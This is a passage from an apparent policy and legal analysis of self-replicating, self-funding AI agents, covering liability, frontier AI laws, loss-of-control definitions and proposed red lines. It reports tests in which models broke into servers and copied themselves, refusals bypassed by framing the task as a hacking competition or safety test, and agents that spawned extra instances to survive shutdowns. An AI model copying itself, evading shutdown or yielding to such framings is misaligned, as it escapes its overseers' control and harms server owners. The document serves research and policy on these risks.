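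Sanctions law is stricter, because the US Treasury can impose civil penalties on Americans who deal with a sanctioned person without knowing it. An American who launched an agent could be liable if it sold its services to a sanctioned customer, though a criminal conviction would require a wilful violation. These rules restrict whom the agent trades with, but not how many copies it makes.

The Treasury might try to sanction the agent itself. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Treasury could not sanction certain programs used by Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. The court found that the programs were not property because nobody could alter them or stop others from using them. An agent's money is property, however, and if it is held in one of the main stablecoins, the company that issues the coin can freeze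 it.

### Negligence and nuisance

Someone who suffers damage from a copy could sue the launcher for negligence. The victim would have to show that the launcher owed them a duty of care, took too little care and so caused the damage. Courts have been reluctant to let people blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Qu and colleagues mention a 2025 case in which a Florida judge allowed a product liability claim over a teenager's suicide to proceed against a chatbot's developers.

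Both defendants were known companies running their own chatbots. Someone harmed by the 900th copy of an agent would have to find the person who launched the original, then persuade a court that this person should have foreseen what the copy did, even though its instructions had been rewritten over several generations of copying. English and American courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which are the most likely kind here. Freelancers who lose work to the copies would have no claim, because competition is lawful.

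Private nuisance protects people's use of their land, so it has little to do with rented servers. The English rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) is also a poor fit. It makes people liable even if they took care, but only for dangerous things that escape from land.

Public nuisance is a more promising charge. Section 78 of the UK's Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022, which applies in England and Wales, makes it an offence to create a risk of serious harm to the public, including injury, loss of property and serious inconvenience. The person must intend such harm or be reckless about it. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. The offence requires neither a break-in nor actual harm, so someone who released a swarm of agents knowing that it might defraud thousands of people could in theory be guilty as soon as they released it.

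Prosecutors have used section 78 mainly against protesters, so applying it to software would be new. The section would also not cover some of the people Ball describes, because in English criminal law people are reckless only if they are aware of the risk. Someone who launches an agent while sincerely believing that computation can never be unsafe is not aware of any risk.

### When a copy commits a crime

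Suppose the fortieth copy switches from translation to phishing because it earns more, and empties 300 people's bank accounts. If the launcher intended this, he is as guilty as if he had used any other tool. If he only thought it possible, a fraud prosecution would probably fail, because fraud normally requires dishonest intent. He would also be hard to convict as an accomplice, since an accomplice helps another person commit a crime and the copy is not legally a person. Possibly nobody would be guilty of the fraud. The law is stricter about deaths. In England, a launcher whose gross negligence killed someone could be guilty of manslaughter even if he intended no harm.

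A launcher's conduct after the launch also matters. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress burning and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger and then done nothing about it once he noticed. A launcher who learns that his copies are damaging people's data, and who could stop them but doesn't, is in a similar position. A launcher who has given away every means of control can do little except warn people, so he would be harder to convict under this rule, and prosecutors would have to rely on what he knew at the launch.

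The financial arrangement between the launcher and the copies affects both the evidence against him and his control over them. Qu and colleagues describe copies that share a wallet with the launcher, pay him part of their surplus or keep everything they earn. A shared wallet leaves a trail to the launcher and lets him hinder the copies by withdrawing the funds. Regular payments also leave a trail and make it harder for him to claim that he knew nothing. Copies that keep their earnings can operate without any financial connection to him after the launch. Someone who releases agents as art or as an experiment has no reason to want their money, so he would be harder to trace than someone who does it for profit.

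Qu and colleagues doubt that legal risk will deter people who act out of ideology or curiosity, especially when a launch is cheap. In the growth example, the first agent needs about 100 dollars.

### The case for leaving paid copying alone

Defenders of self-funding agents can reply that many such launches harm nobody. The hosting company gets its rent, the customers get a service they chose, and an agent that provides nothing useful runs out of money. Ordinary cloud software already starts copies of itself when traffic rises, without a person approving each one.

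The research project *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) has similarly modest aims. Its agents form a network for delivering files. After a human starts the first agent, the agents rent servers and copy themselves, and each copy inherits economic settings. The researchers ran the code on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market before any full release. *The Agent Economy* (2026) is more ambitious and proposes that AI agents become "genuine economic peers to humans", with identities independent of any human operator.

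Christopher also reports that the software developer Nader Dabit replied to Buterin, arguing that progress in cryptocurrency has mostly come from people who built something strange before anyone understood why it mattered. Christopher wanted more experiments like Automaton, but in controlled settings. Ball opposes a full ban on self-sovereign agents, partly because it would push lawful ones towards crime.

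These are good reasons not to ban all paid-for copying. But having to pay its own bills is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because an agent can pay with stolen money as easily as with earned money, and its bills don't cover any harm it does to third parties. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should include its operator. The harmless examples would lose little under such a rule, since a file-delivery network works just as well if a known person can switch it off. The owner in case (c) could keep that ability too, but neither an approval-based ban nor the law on break-ins requires him to.

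## Frontier AI laws and the launcher who gives up or loses control

According to premise 2 of the division-of-labour argument, if a human decided on the copying, any wrong lies in that human's use of the system. This fits a thief who directs a worm from start to finish. It fits less well once nobody can stop the copies, because the danger may then have little to do with the launcher's purpose. The European Union, California and New York now have laws on frontier models, the most powerful AI models. They are a good test of the premise because they cover both misuse and loss of control.

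### Three launchers

Suppose that three people each rent servers and start a self-copying agent that runs on the same open-weight model:

- Anna can stop her copies. She holds the only key to the wallet that pays for the servers, and every copy checks a web page each hour and shuts down if she has posted a stop message.
- Ben gives up control by design. He wants his agents to be independent, so he gives each copy its own wallet, deletes his keys and leaves out any stop command.
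- Clara loses control by mistake. She built in the same stop message as Anna, but some of her copies have rewritten their software and no longer check the page.

The model's developer gave up the power to stop any of these agents when it published the weights. Anna still has control of hers. Ben has none, but he gave it up on purpose, so "lost" is an odd word for his case. Clara has lost control of hers in the ordinary sense, as Morris did when his worm spread faster than his warning. The copies are not beyond everyone's control, because the hosting companies can still delete them, at least until the copies move faster than the companies can find them.

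Anna and Clara may not know which position they are in until they post the stop message. Suppose Clara has 1,000 copies and the message stops 990 of them. If the other ten double every 50 days, there will be 1,000 again in about 11 months.

In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI temporarily lost control of its agents. Unlike Ben's launch, the incident involved no self-replication, and OpenAI had not approved the intrusion. According to Hyperdimensional, the agents did not even try to obtain other computing power. An approval-based ban on copying would not have applied.

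### The European texts

The EU AI Act's recitals explain its purposes but are not binding. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists risks from general-purpose models, including "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". A thief who launches a worm falls under intentional misuse, and Clara falls under unintended issues of control. If Ben only wants his agents to sell translations, he falls under neither, because he has no harmful purpose and intended the lack of control.

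The same recital separately lists models "making copies of themselves". This entry doesn't depend on anyone's intent, so it covers Anna, Ben and Clara.

The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, gives more detail. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to assess four risks, including loss of control and cyber offence. Its definition of loss of control does not specify which humans must have lost the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model. Clara's launch fits this definition. Ben's probably does too, because after he deletes his keys no human can reliably shut his agents down, even though he chose that result. The chapter's list of causes includes only things a model does, not a launcher's decision to give up control, but the list is open-ended.

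Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by making them much easier for "malicious actors". A thief's worm can therefore count as cyber offence while he controls it, and also as loss of control once he cannot stop it.

Two parts of the Code cover both misuse and loss of control. The first lists the ability to self-replicate as a possible source of any of the four risks, so a company should also ask how replication would help an attacker. The second defines the exfiltration of model weights as their removal from secure storage "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". A signatory that learns that its model was involved in such a breach must report it within five days, regardless of who or what caused it. This is sensible because a company that finds its weights on a stranger's server may not know for weeks whether a person or a program put them there.

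### California and New York

California's SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025, makes large developers of frontier models explain publicly how they manage "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

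- (A) give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- (B) carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- (C) evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

Part (B) depends on whether the attack is meaningfully supervised, not on who wanted it. If a thief orders a worm to spread and then leaves it unsupervised, the attack can still fall under part (B) even though he ordered it. If he instead approves every break-in, the attack probably falls outside part (B), although the worm may do just as much damage. Computer crime law still covers him in that case, but part (B) does not require developers to plan for him.

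Part (C) covers Clara's agents if they do enough harm, because they evade their user's control. It is less clear whether it covers Ben's, because evading control suggests that somebody is trying to exercise it, and neither Ben nor the developer of his open-weight model is doing so. The statute also requires developers to report a "loss of control" that causes death or injury, but it doesn't define the phrase. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity, so it would not cover a lawful launch by a federal agency.

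New York's RAISE Act originally made a distinction much like the one in an approval-based ban. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to report certain incidents, including a frontier model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user". Copying that a user had requested would not have counted. A separate entry covered the theft, malicious use or escape of a model's weights, so the law would still have covered the thief. Ben, who asked for the copying and meant no harm, might not have come under either entry.

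The final version follows California's law much more closely. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, described the two as similar before the governor signed New York's. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Because it adopts California's approach, it leaves the same uncertainty about Ben.

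### Research on loss of control

Research on loss of control tends to leave out deliberate launchers. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders could use public records and cybersecurity methods to detect AI systems operating beyond human control. It sets aside malicious use, in which a human directs the AI system as a tool, and describes loss of control as involving systems that act outside human direction because of misalignment, drift or behaviour that emerges on its own. Ben's agents also act outside human direction, but not for any of these reasons.

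They also quote a definition from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. It describes a system that "diverges from authorised constraints" so far that its human operator can no longer prevent unwanted results or return it to a safe state. If Ben set no constraints, his agents would not meet this definition, because they could not diverge from any.

| Wording | Anna keeps control | Ben gives it up | Clara loses it |
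|---|---|---|---|
| EU recital 110: "unintended issues of control" | no | no | yes |
| EU Code of Practice: humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | no | probably | yes |
| California's SB 53: a model evades the control of its developer or user | no | probably not | yes, if the harm is large enough |
| International AI Safety Report: outside anyone's control, and extremely costly or impossible to regain | no | only if the hosting companies cannot stop the copies either | only if the hosting companies cannot stop the copies either |
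| Institute for Security and Technology: outside authorised constraints, and the operator cannot restore a safe state | no | no, if he set no constraints | yes |

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as the developer's inability to reliably predict or steer a system. They review only cases that no human intended. They also leave out systems to which people have delegated decisions, meaning systems that don't wait for commands but act on what they calculate humans would approve of. Ben's launch is therefore excluded on both grounds. However, they note that research on replication is also useful for studying misuse.

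Australia's AI Safety Institute published a similar exclusion in August 2026. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) discusses groups of agents that replicate without anyone's permission, but it does not examine failures in which a person breaks the agreed rules. An earlier analysis, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, applied safety engineering methods to AI systems and left the study of systems with no single controller to later work.

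These limits are reasonable for any one study, but experts on misuse may leave Ben's case to experts on loss of control, who have already excluded it.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, drew the boundary differently. Its 2024 rogue replication threat model, as Air and colleagues summarise it, concerns autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. This definition is based on what the agents do, so Ben's agents could qualify despite his approval. Air and colleagues distinguish worms that humans deploy deliberately from rogue agents that replicate on their own initiative. But they describe the rogue agents as a growing population "that no one owns and no one can easily shut down", which would also be true of Ben's agents.

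The distinction is also hard to apply. Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for unexpected copies in public hosting records and in the logs of certificates that websites use to prove their identity. An analyst who found 300 copies of an agent this way could not tell from the records alone whether a human had ordered them. The analyst would have to report the copies before determining which category they belonged to.

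Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to the companies that run AI models the most reliable structural sign that an agent is operating. This traffic would reveal agents that depend on a commercial model, but not copies that each run their own model. Bollinger and colleagues concede that outsiders can see much less when an agent runs entirely on its own hardware.

Their 14 interviews with experts also point to a slower way of ending up like Clara. As agents prove useful, people check the agents' work less carefully, lose track of what the agents have done and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. If an owner reads every message in January but has gradually stopped by June, there is no single mistake that an investigator could date.

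### Whom the duties bind

Classifying a launch helps only if somebody then has a duty to act. The European duties fall on the companies that provide the models. Under the passage of the AI Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, providers of models with systemic risk must test them, in particular before first placing them on the market. MultiState likewise notes that SB 53 regulates developers instead of "deployers", the businesses that use AI tools. The AI Act places some duties on deployers, but most concern listed high-risk uses such as hiring. The rules on frontier models don't require Anna, Ben or Clara to keep control of their agents.

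Changing a model before launching it would rarely make the launcher a developer in the legal sense. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training a model to stop refusing orders takes far less computing power. In California, a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to train a frontier model. A launcher who makes small changes to someone else's model would probably not qualify.

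Even so, developers' duties can affect what a launcher can do. Under the Code of Practice, a company has to consider how easily someone could strip out a model's safeguards and how it plans to release the model. It must also test the model with at least the skill that a relevant "misuse actor" would have. These requirements have their effect before release, when the company can still keep the weights private, because it can do little afterwards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the security measures for a model apply only until its parameters can be publicly downloaded.

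The Palisade tests give some idea of how well built-in safeguards work in open-weight models. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused the instruction to break in and copy itself in 77 of 124 first-stage runs, often calling it unauthorized access. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B refused in none of 31. Air and colleagues found they could get around the refusals by presenting the task as a hacking competition or a safety test.

The laws also require reports after something has gone wrong. Signatories to the European code must watch the news, police reports and social media for serious incidents involving their models. If a model contributes to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, they have two days to tell the authorities. Californian frontier developers have 15 days to report most critical incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Members of the public can report incidents too.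 A report could warn the authorities about Ben's agents, but it wouldn't give anyone the means to stop them.

### Models below the thresholds

Many launchers would use models too small for these laws. SB 53 covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, counting later modifications. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, has systemic risk, though the Commission can also designate smaller models.

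Engineers estimate training computation roughly as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens in the training data. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across four rented machines in the Palisade test, has 27 billion parameters. Its developer, Alibaba, said that it trained the earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If it used the same amount again, the estimate is:

6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations

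That is about 6 per cent of California's threshold and 58 per cent of the European one. Alibaba would have needed to train the model on about 617 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold. The estimate leaves out later training, which could bring the model closer to the European threshold but would hardly bring it closer to California's.

California's legislators chose the thresholds to follow the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies, and a developer can work out how much computing power it will use before it starts training. The thresholds are a fair compromise for risks that only the strongest models pose, but they suit self-replication poorly because a small model is easier to copy and can run on more machines.

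The legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions.

### Replication in the companies' own policies

Anthropic and OpenAI have safety policies that tie certain precautions to what a model can do. Air and colleagues trace how both companies have reduced the role of autonomous replication in these policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first treated the ability to replicate as a reason to apply ASL-3, the third of its safety levels. Version 2.0, from October 2024, made it a "checkpoint" that would prompt further tests and faster work on safeguards but would not by itself require ASL-3. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed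 replication from the ASL-3 thresholds.

In April 2025, OpenAI similarly moved autonomous replication in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework from the tracked categories, which can hold up a release, to the research categories, which cannot. OpenAI said the research categories could lead to severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, such as being plausible and measurable. Its description of the replication category includes models that act on instruction as well as models that act on their own initiative.

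Uuk and colleagues give OpenAI's reasoning some support. They found only two suitable studies of autonomous replication, one with weak evidence that models can do it and one with weak evidence that they can't, and rated the evidence "speculative". But their review only covers models up to mid-2025. The Palisade experiments have since measured the whole process from break-in to working copy, which makes it harder to argue that it can't be measured.

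OpenAI could also reply that it still tracks hacking ability, and that a model that cannot break in cannot run a worm. That is a good answer for the thief but not for Ben, whose agents pay for their servers and may not need to hack anything. OpenAI's policy will likely change further, since Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company was revising its rules. In any case, these policies bind only the companies that write them, and Ben uses somebody else's model.

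### Whether a chosen launch is only misuse

Several experts besides Bengio and colleagues reject the idea that an AI risk must be either misuse or an accident. In the 2019 Lawfare article *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They wanted policymakers to look at the earlier conditions that made the harm likely. In Ben's case, the most important condition is that nobody can recall the agents, and he created that condition before any of them did harm.

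A defender of premise 2 could answer that releasing agents that no one can recall is itself a bad way of using them, so Ben's launch is misuse after all. Misuse can be defined that broadly, but premise 3 then holds only if misuse law forbids irresponsible releases as well as harmful purposes. Computer crime law does not forbid Ben's release if he pays for his servers, and the frontier AI laws place no duty on him. If misuse instead requires a harmful purpose, premise 2 is false for Ben, because his wrong was giving up control of the agents, not what he wanted them to do.

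Clara's case damages the premise less. People lose control of machines by mistake every day, and courts handle the results under negligence law, which doesn't need a special category for AI.

Ball compares the arrival of self-sovereign agents to the introduction of a new species into an ecosystem, and thinks that people may one day regard deliberate releases as crimes. Section 14 of the UK's Wildlife and Countryside Act 1981 already makes it an offence to release a non-native animal into the wild, or to allow one to escape, whatever the person's purpose. Someone who took all reasonable steps to prevent the escape has a defence. A similar rule for software would apply to Ben, and to Clara if she had been careless, but not to Anna. An approval-based ban cannot distinguish between them this way, because all three approved the copying.

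## Banning the behaviour whoever orders it

An approval-based ban exempts people who launch self-spreading AI on purpose, because any human can give the approval, including the launcher. The simplest fix is to forbid AI systems to copy themselves, no matter who gives the order. In March 2025, nine members of a World Economic Forum council on the future of AI, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, published a list of possible red lines that included such a rule.

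### A limit on the system instead of the user

The council's list consists of behaviour red lines, not use red lines. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* illustrates the difference with examples about surveillance. A use red line forbids people to deploy AI for mass surveillance of public spaces, even if the system is capable of it. A behaviour red line requires developers to build systems that cannot do it. If a homeowner asks an AI agent to make his house more secure, the agent must not track his neighbours' movements, even if he tells it to and has a good reason.

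Speaking in Hong Kong in January 2025, Russell explained why such rules are needed. Gu (2025), in *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*, quotes him as saying that general-purpose AI "can go wrong in so many ways" that nobody can easily write down what safety means. But people can still write down some things they definitely don't want a system to do.

This kind of rule would be unfamiliar in many countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that AI rules in those jurisdictions mostly govern how AI is used, whereas the international debate on red lines focuses on what AI systems can do.

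Under the council's replication line, AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves", with no exception for human approval. Suppose the thief in case (b) subscribes to an AI service whose developer has complied. He orders the system to spread through other people's computers, and it refuses, as it would if the developer gave the order. Nobody has to deter him, identify him or prove what he intended, because the developer made the system refuse such orders before releasing it. The council mentions certification based on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Monitoring and automatic shutdown would be a second defence in case the argument was wrong.

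Another line on the list forbids AI systems from breaking into computers. The thief's worm crosses both lines, so the list would cover him even without the replication line. The owner in case (c), who rents his servers, crosses only the replication line, so its exact wording matters most for him. The council stressed that listing a red line did not mean advocating its use in regulation.

### What "autonomously" leaves open

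The word "autonomously" is as ambiguous here as in the IDAIS line on cyberattacks. If it means that no human decided on the copying, the rule again exempts copying that a human approved. If it means that no human guides the individual steps, a system that spreads after a one-line order from a human breaks the rule.

The list contains evidence for both meanings. The introduction mentions "unauthorized self-replication", which favours the first. But the council defines unacceptable behaviours as actions a system must not take whether or not they serve a human request, which favours the second. The line on physical attacks also favours the second. It forbids AI systems from inflicting physical harm "autonomously" except, possibly, in explicitly authorised contexts such as regulated military uses. The council would not have needed that exception if an authorised action could never be autonomous.

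Even under the second meaning, the thief could evade the ban. He could have his worm stop before each copy and wait for him to press a key, so that he formally guides every step. If he wrote a small program to press the key for him, a court would presumably treat it as part of the AI system, but the wording doesn't define where the system ends. He could also use a strong model to install a weaker one, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the Palisade tests, and argue that the strong model has not copied itself.

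More precise wording would help only up to a point. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found that researchers disagreed about red lines and that even supporters saw difficulties with them. Thresholds such as "autonomous self-improvement" are hard to measure, but one participant observed that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it relates to the abstract risk behind it. For example, a rule against moving more than 10 gigabytes of model weights without a key press would be easy to test but also easy to avoid.

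### Supervision instead of approval

Liu, Yu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory use a different criterion in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). They define self-replication as an AI agent setting up a complete, working replica of itself on other machines "without human supervision". They wrote the definition for tests, but a ban could adopt it.

A supervision-based ban would cover launchers who walk away, because supervision has to continue, whereas a human gives approval only once. The thief's order still counts as approval after his arrest, but he cannot supervise a worm from prison, so every copy it made from then on would break the ban. It would also cover Ben, who deleted his keys to his rented agents, and a military dead hand whose commanders had died.

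The wording doesn't cover a thief who stays at his screen, because he is supervising the worm. It also leaves unclear how much attention supervision requires. Anna can stop all her copies but might go a week without looking at them. She complies if supervision means being able to intervene, but if it means watching, she breaks the ban whenever a copy replicates while she sleeps.

### The termination principle

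Under the Global Call's termination principle, somebody must be able to stop an AI system immediately if humans lose control of it. The campaign took this principle from the 2018 Universal Guidelines for AI. According to the campaign's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, those guidelines contain an obligation to shut a system down once human control can no longer be ensured. That obligation doesn't help against Ben, because he cannot shut down agents he has no means of reaching. The campaign's version applies earlier, when he builds agents without a stop command.

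Anna would probably comply, but her copies check for her stop message only once an hour, so negotiators would have to decide whether that counts as "immediately". Clara would be in breach because some of her copies stopped checking for the message, even if she had no way of knowing. A thief emptying people's bank accounts would comply as long as he had built in a working stop command.

The principle could be very strict on open-weight models, because their developers cannot stop copies that other people run. If the principle applies to models, it forbids publishing the weights. If it applies only to complete systems, whoever builds the system must comply.

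| Rule | Thief who watches his worm | Thief who walks away | Ben, who gives up control of rented agents | Company agent that adds copies of itself at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-based ban, as a limit on conduct | no breach | no breach | no breach | no breach if somebody approved it |
| No copying without human guidance | breach, unless he guides each copy | breach | breach | breach |
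| No copying without human supervision | no breach | breach | breach | breach if nobody is on duty |
| Termination principle | breach, unless somebody can stop it at once | breach, unless somebody can stop it at once | breach | no breach if the company can stop it at once |

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader limit on behaviour. AI agents should be loyal to their principals, the people they work for, but refuse to break the law for them, at least in high-stakes settings. The law would impose duties on the agents directly, without giving them rights, and would require developers to design agents that comply. The proposal follows the law on human agents, who must still obey the law themselves and are accountable if they break it, as *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains in a critical evaluation.

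They contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law when doing so serves their principal and they expect to get away with it. In one of their scenarios, set in 2028, criminals tell an agent to search a chat group for people who have made money from cryptocurrency and extort them. It finds a 16-year-old whose $1,000 investment is now worth more than $100,000, works out who he is and blackmails him with fabricated images. He pays $90,000. A law-following agent would have refused the order.

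O'Keefe and colleagues expect considerable demand for AI henchmen, because every legal constraint makes an agent less useful to somebody. Henchmen would also be more useful to criminals than human accomplices. They would be less likely to betray their principal for a plea bargain, and their memories could be erasable. They might hide their crimes from the principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them.

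A law-following agent refuses the thief's order because breaking into computers is illegal. Computer crime law may not cover the user who tells an agent to stay online and only risks a break-in, but this design would also help in that case. O'Keefe and colleagues provisionally treat an agent as violating the law if a human who took similar actions would probably be violating it. A human who guessed a password to enter a stranger's server would be breaking the law, so the agent must not do it, whatever its user intended.

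The rule does not cover the owner in case (c). A human may lawfully rent a server, pay for it and install software on it, so a law-following agent may do the same a thousand times. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the general problem that laws written for humans may be inadequate for actions that are harmless when a person takes them but "socially noxious" when AI takes them at superhuman speed or scale. No law yet makes it an offence to release agents that nobody can recall. If legislators passed one, a law-following agent would refuse to help.

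Governments are a harder case than the thief. O'Keefe and colleagues most strongly favour requiring law-following AI agents in government, where officials' immunities weaken other remedies. But American hacking law exempts authorised intelligence activity, so an intelligence agency's AI agent could obey an order to spread through foreign computers, unless it also had to follow the laws of the countries it entered. O'Keefe and colleagues are uncertain which laws the agents should follow.

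They are also unsure what to require of private developers and users. One option they give is to ban knowingly possessing an agent that does not follow the law. The ban would apply to the thief as soon as he had a system he knew would obey criminal orders, before it infected any machine. But they warn that strict limits on possession could create risks of their own, and that requiring approval before release could restrict innovation and personal liberty. The idea of law-following AI is still tentative, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call it a "plausibly desirable" form of technology.

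### Whether AI systems refuse

All of these designs depend on systems that reliably refuse. Air and colleagues recorded how often models refused in the Palisade tests. The success rates they emphasise exclude refused runs, while the last column of the table counts those runs as failures.

| Model | Refusals | Refusal rate | Working copies as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 of 36 | 0% | 6% |
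| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 43 | 14% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 of 40 | 10% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 3 of 50 | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42 of 127 | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46 of 82 | 56% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 | 19% | 27% |

OpenAI's models refused more often with each release, and refusals cut GPT-5.4's success rate from 33 to 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely refused, so its success rate fell only from 81 to 73 per cent.

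The researchers introduced the task to these models in seven ways. One was neutral, and the other six presented it as a hacking competition, a benchmark, a penetration test (an attack that the owner has agreed to), a red-team exercise, research or a safety evaluation. A model that goes along with a supposed test might refuse an obvious crime, so the refusal rates probably understate how often these models would refuse a thief who admitted his plan. But a thief has no reason to admit it and could easily claim that the attack was a test.

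Refusal rates also varied widely within a single model. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in most runs against the first target, in none of 114 runs against the second, and in 78 per cent of 421 runs in the third stage. A thief can also try again after a refusal. If GPT-5.4 refused each request independently with a probability of 56 per cent, it would refuse five times in a row only about 6 per cent of the time. OpenAI might notice the attempts and close his account, but no company monitors him when he runs an open-weight model on his own machine.

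Models' refusals to break into a server are weak evidence about case (c), because the owner there doesn't ask for a break-in. Liu and colleagues ran tests closer to his situation. They told models to keep an online service available while an automatic process kept shutting down instances of it. The instructions did not mention copying, but 18 of the 21 model configurations started at least one new instance in some runs, and six did so in every run.

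Some models went much further than the task required. Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeded three instances in 80 per cent of runs, but it completed the task in only 20 per cent, by setting up a separate deployment that the shutdowns did not affect. Liu and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which some highly capable models stayed within their limits throughout, so ability alone does not make a model copy itself. However, a threat of shutdown could lead models to attempt copying despite a prohibition. The models in the shutdown test date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

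*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* concedes that developers of many current language models "probably" cannot prove that their systems will respect a given red line. Developers often can't tell why a model makes a particular decision, and people deliberately search for prompts that defeat its safeguards, so a low error rate in ordinary tests isn't enough. The paper argues that developers should have to meet the standard anyway, just as nuclear regulators set the required level of safety even if the operator doesn't yet know how to build a plant that meets it. If regulators applied this standard to self-replication today, they would probably have to keep many of the most capable models off the market.

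### What the stricter rule costs

The tests by Liu and colleagues also show that the forbidden behaviour can be ordinary. Cloud software routinely starts new instances of a service, but they treated this as self-replication because an AI agent decided to do it. A company could comply with the rule and still run backups and scaling by leaving the decision to an engineer or to conventional software with fixed limits. It could not put an AI agent in charge of the agent's own servers. That is a modest burden now, but it will grow if companies hand more of their operations to agents.

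The World Economic Forum council wanted red lines to be clear, universal and obviously unacceptable to cross. Breaking into a hospital's computers meets that last test, but an AI putting a second copy of itself on a rented server doesn't, at least until there are thousands of copies that nobody can stop. Removing the approval exception therefore gives up some of the easy agreement that makes the narrower ban attractive to rival governments. A former researcher at a frontier AI company, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule is harder to evade by argument, but it also blocks harmless copying.

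An absolute rule would also stop security research like the Palisade and Toronto work, which needed models that would attack and copy on command. Regulators could instead license some researchers to use unlocked systems. This would bring back approval, but it would come from a public authority rather than the launcher. The licence would have to control who gets the unlocked system, because a model that reads only the request cannot easily distinguish a penetration tester from a thief who claims to be one.

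The rule's most serious weakness is that it binds developers who comply but not people who remove the safety training from open-weight models. Liu and colleagues report that in late 2025 open models accounted for about a third of usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many AI models. The rule could still keep a thief from using the strongest closed models, which matters because Claude Opus 4.6 produced working copies far more often than any of the Qwen models. Regulators could also make developers responsible for what others do to a published model. But nobody has yet found a reliable way to keep a model refusing after someone alters it, so this would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of capable models. It would also come too late for Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can already download.

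## Punishing the launch, checking who rents computers and removing the copies

Someone who has already downloaded a capable model still has to start the system, find computers for it and leave copies on machines that other people own. Governments could act at each step by punishing the launch, making hosting companies check who their customers are, and deleting the copies.

### No offence of launching yet

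By mid-October 2026, no country appears to have made it a crime to release self-replicating AI as such, and no public bill appears to propose doing so. California's Penal Code comes close. Section 502 punishes anyone who knowingly introduces a "computer contaminant" into a computer or network, and the definition mentions self-replicating instructions. But it only covers instructions designed to act on information without the permission of the information's owner, so it includes a worm that breaks into other people's computers but not an agent that its owner runs on rented servers.

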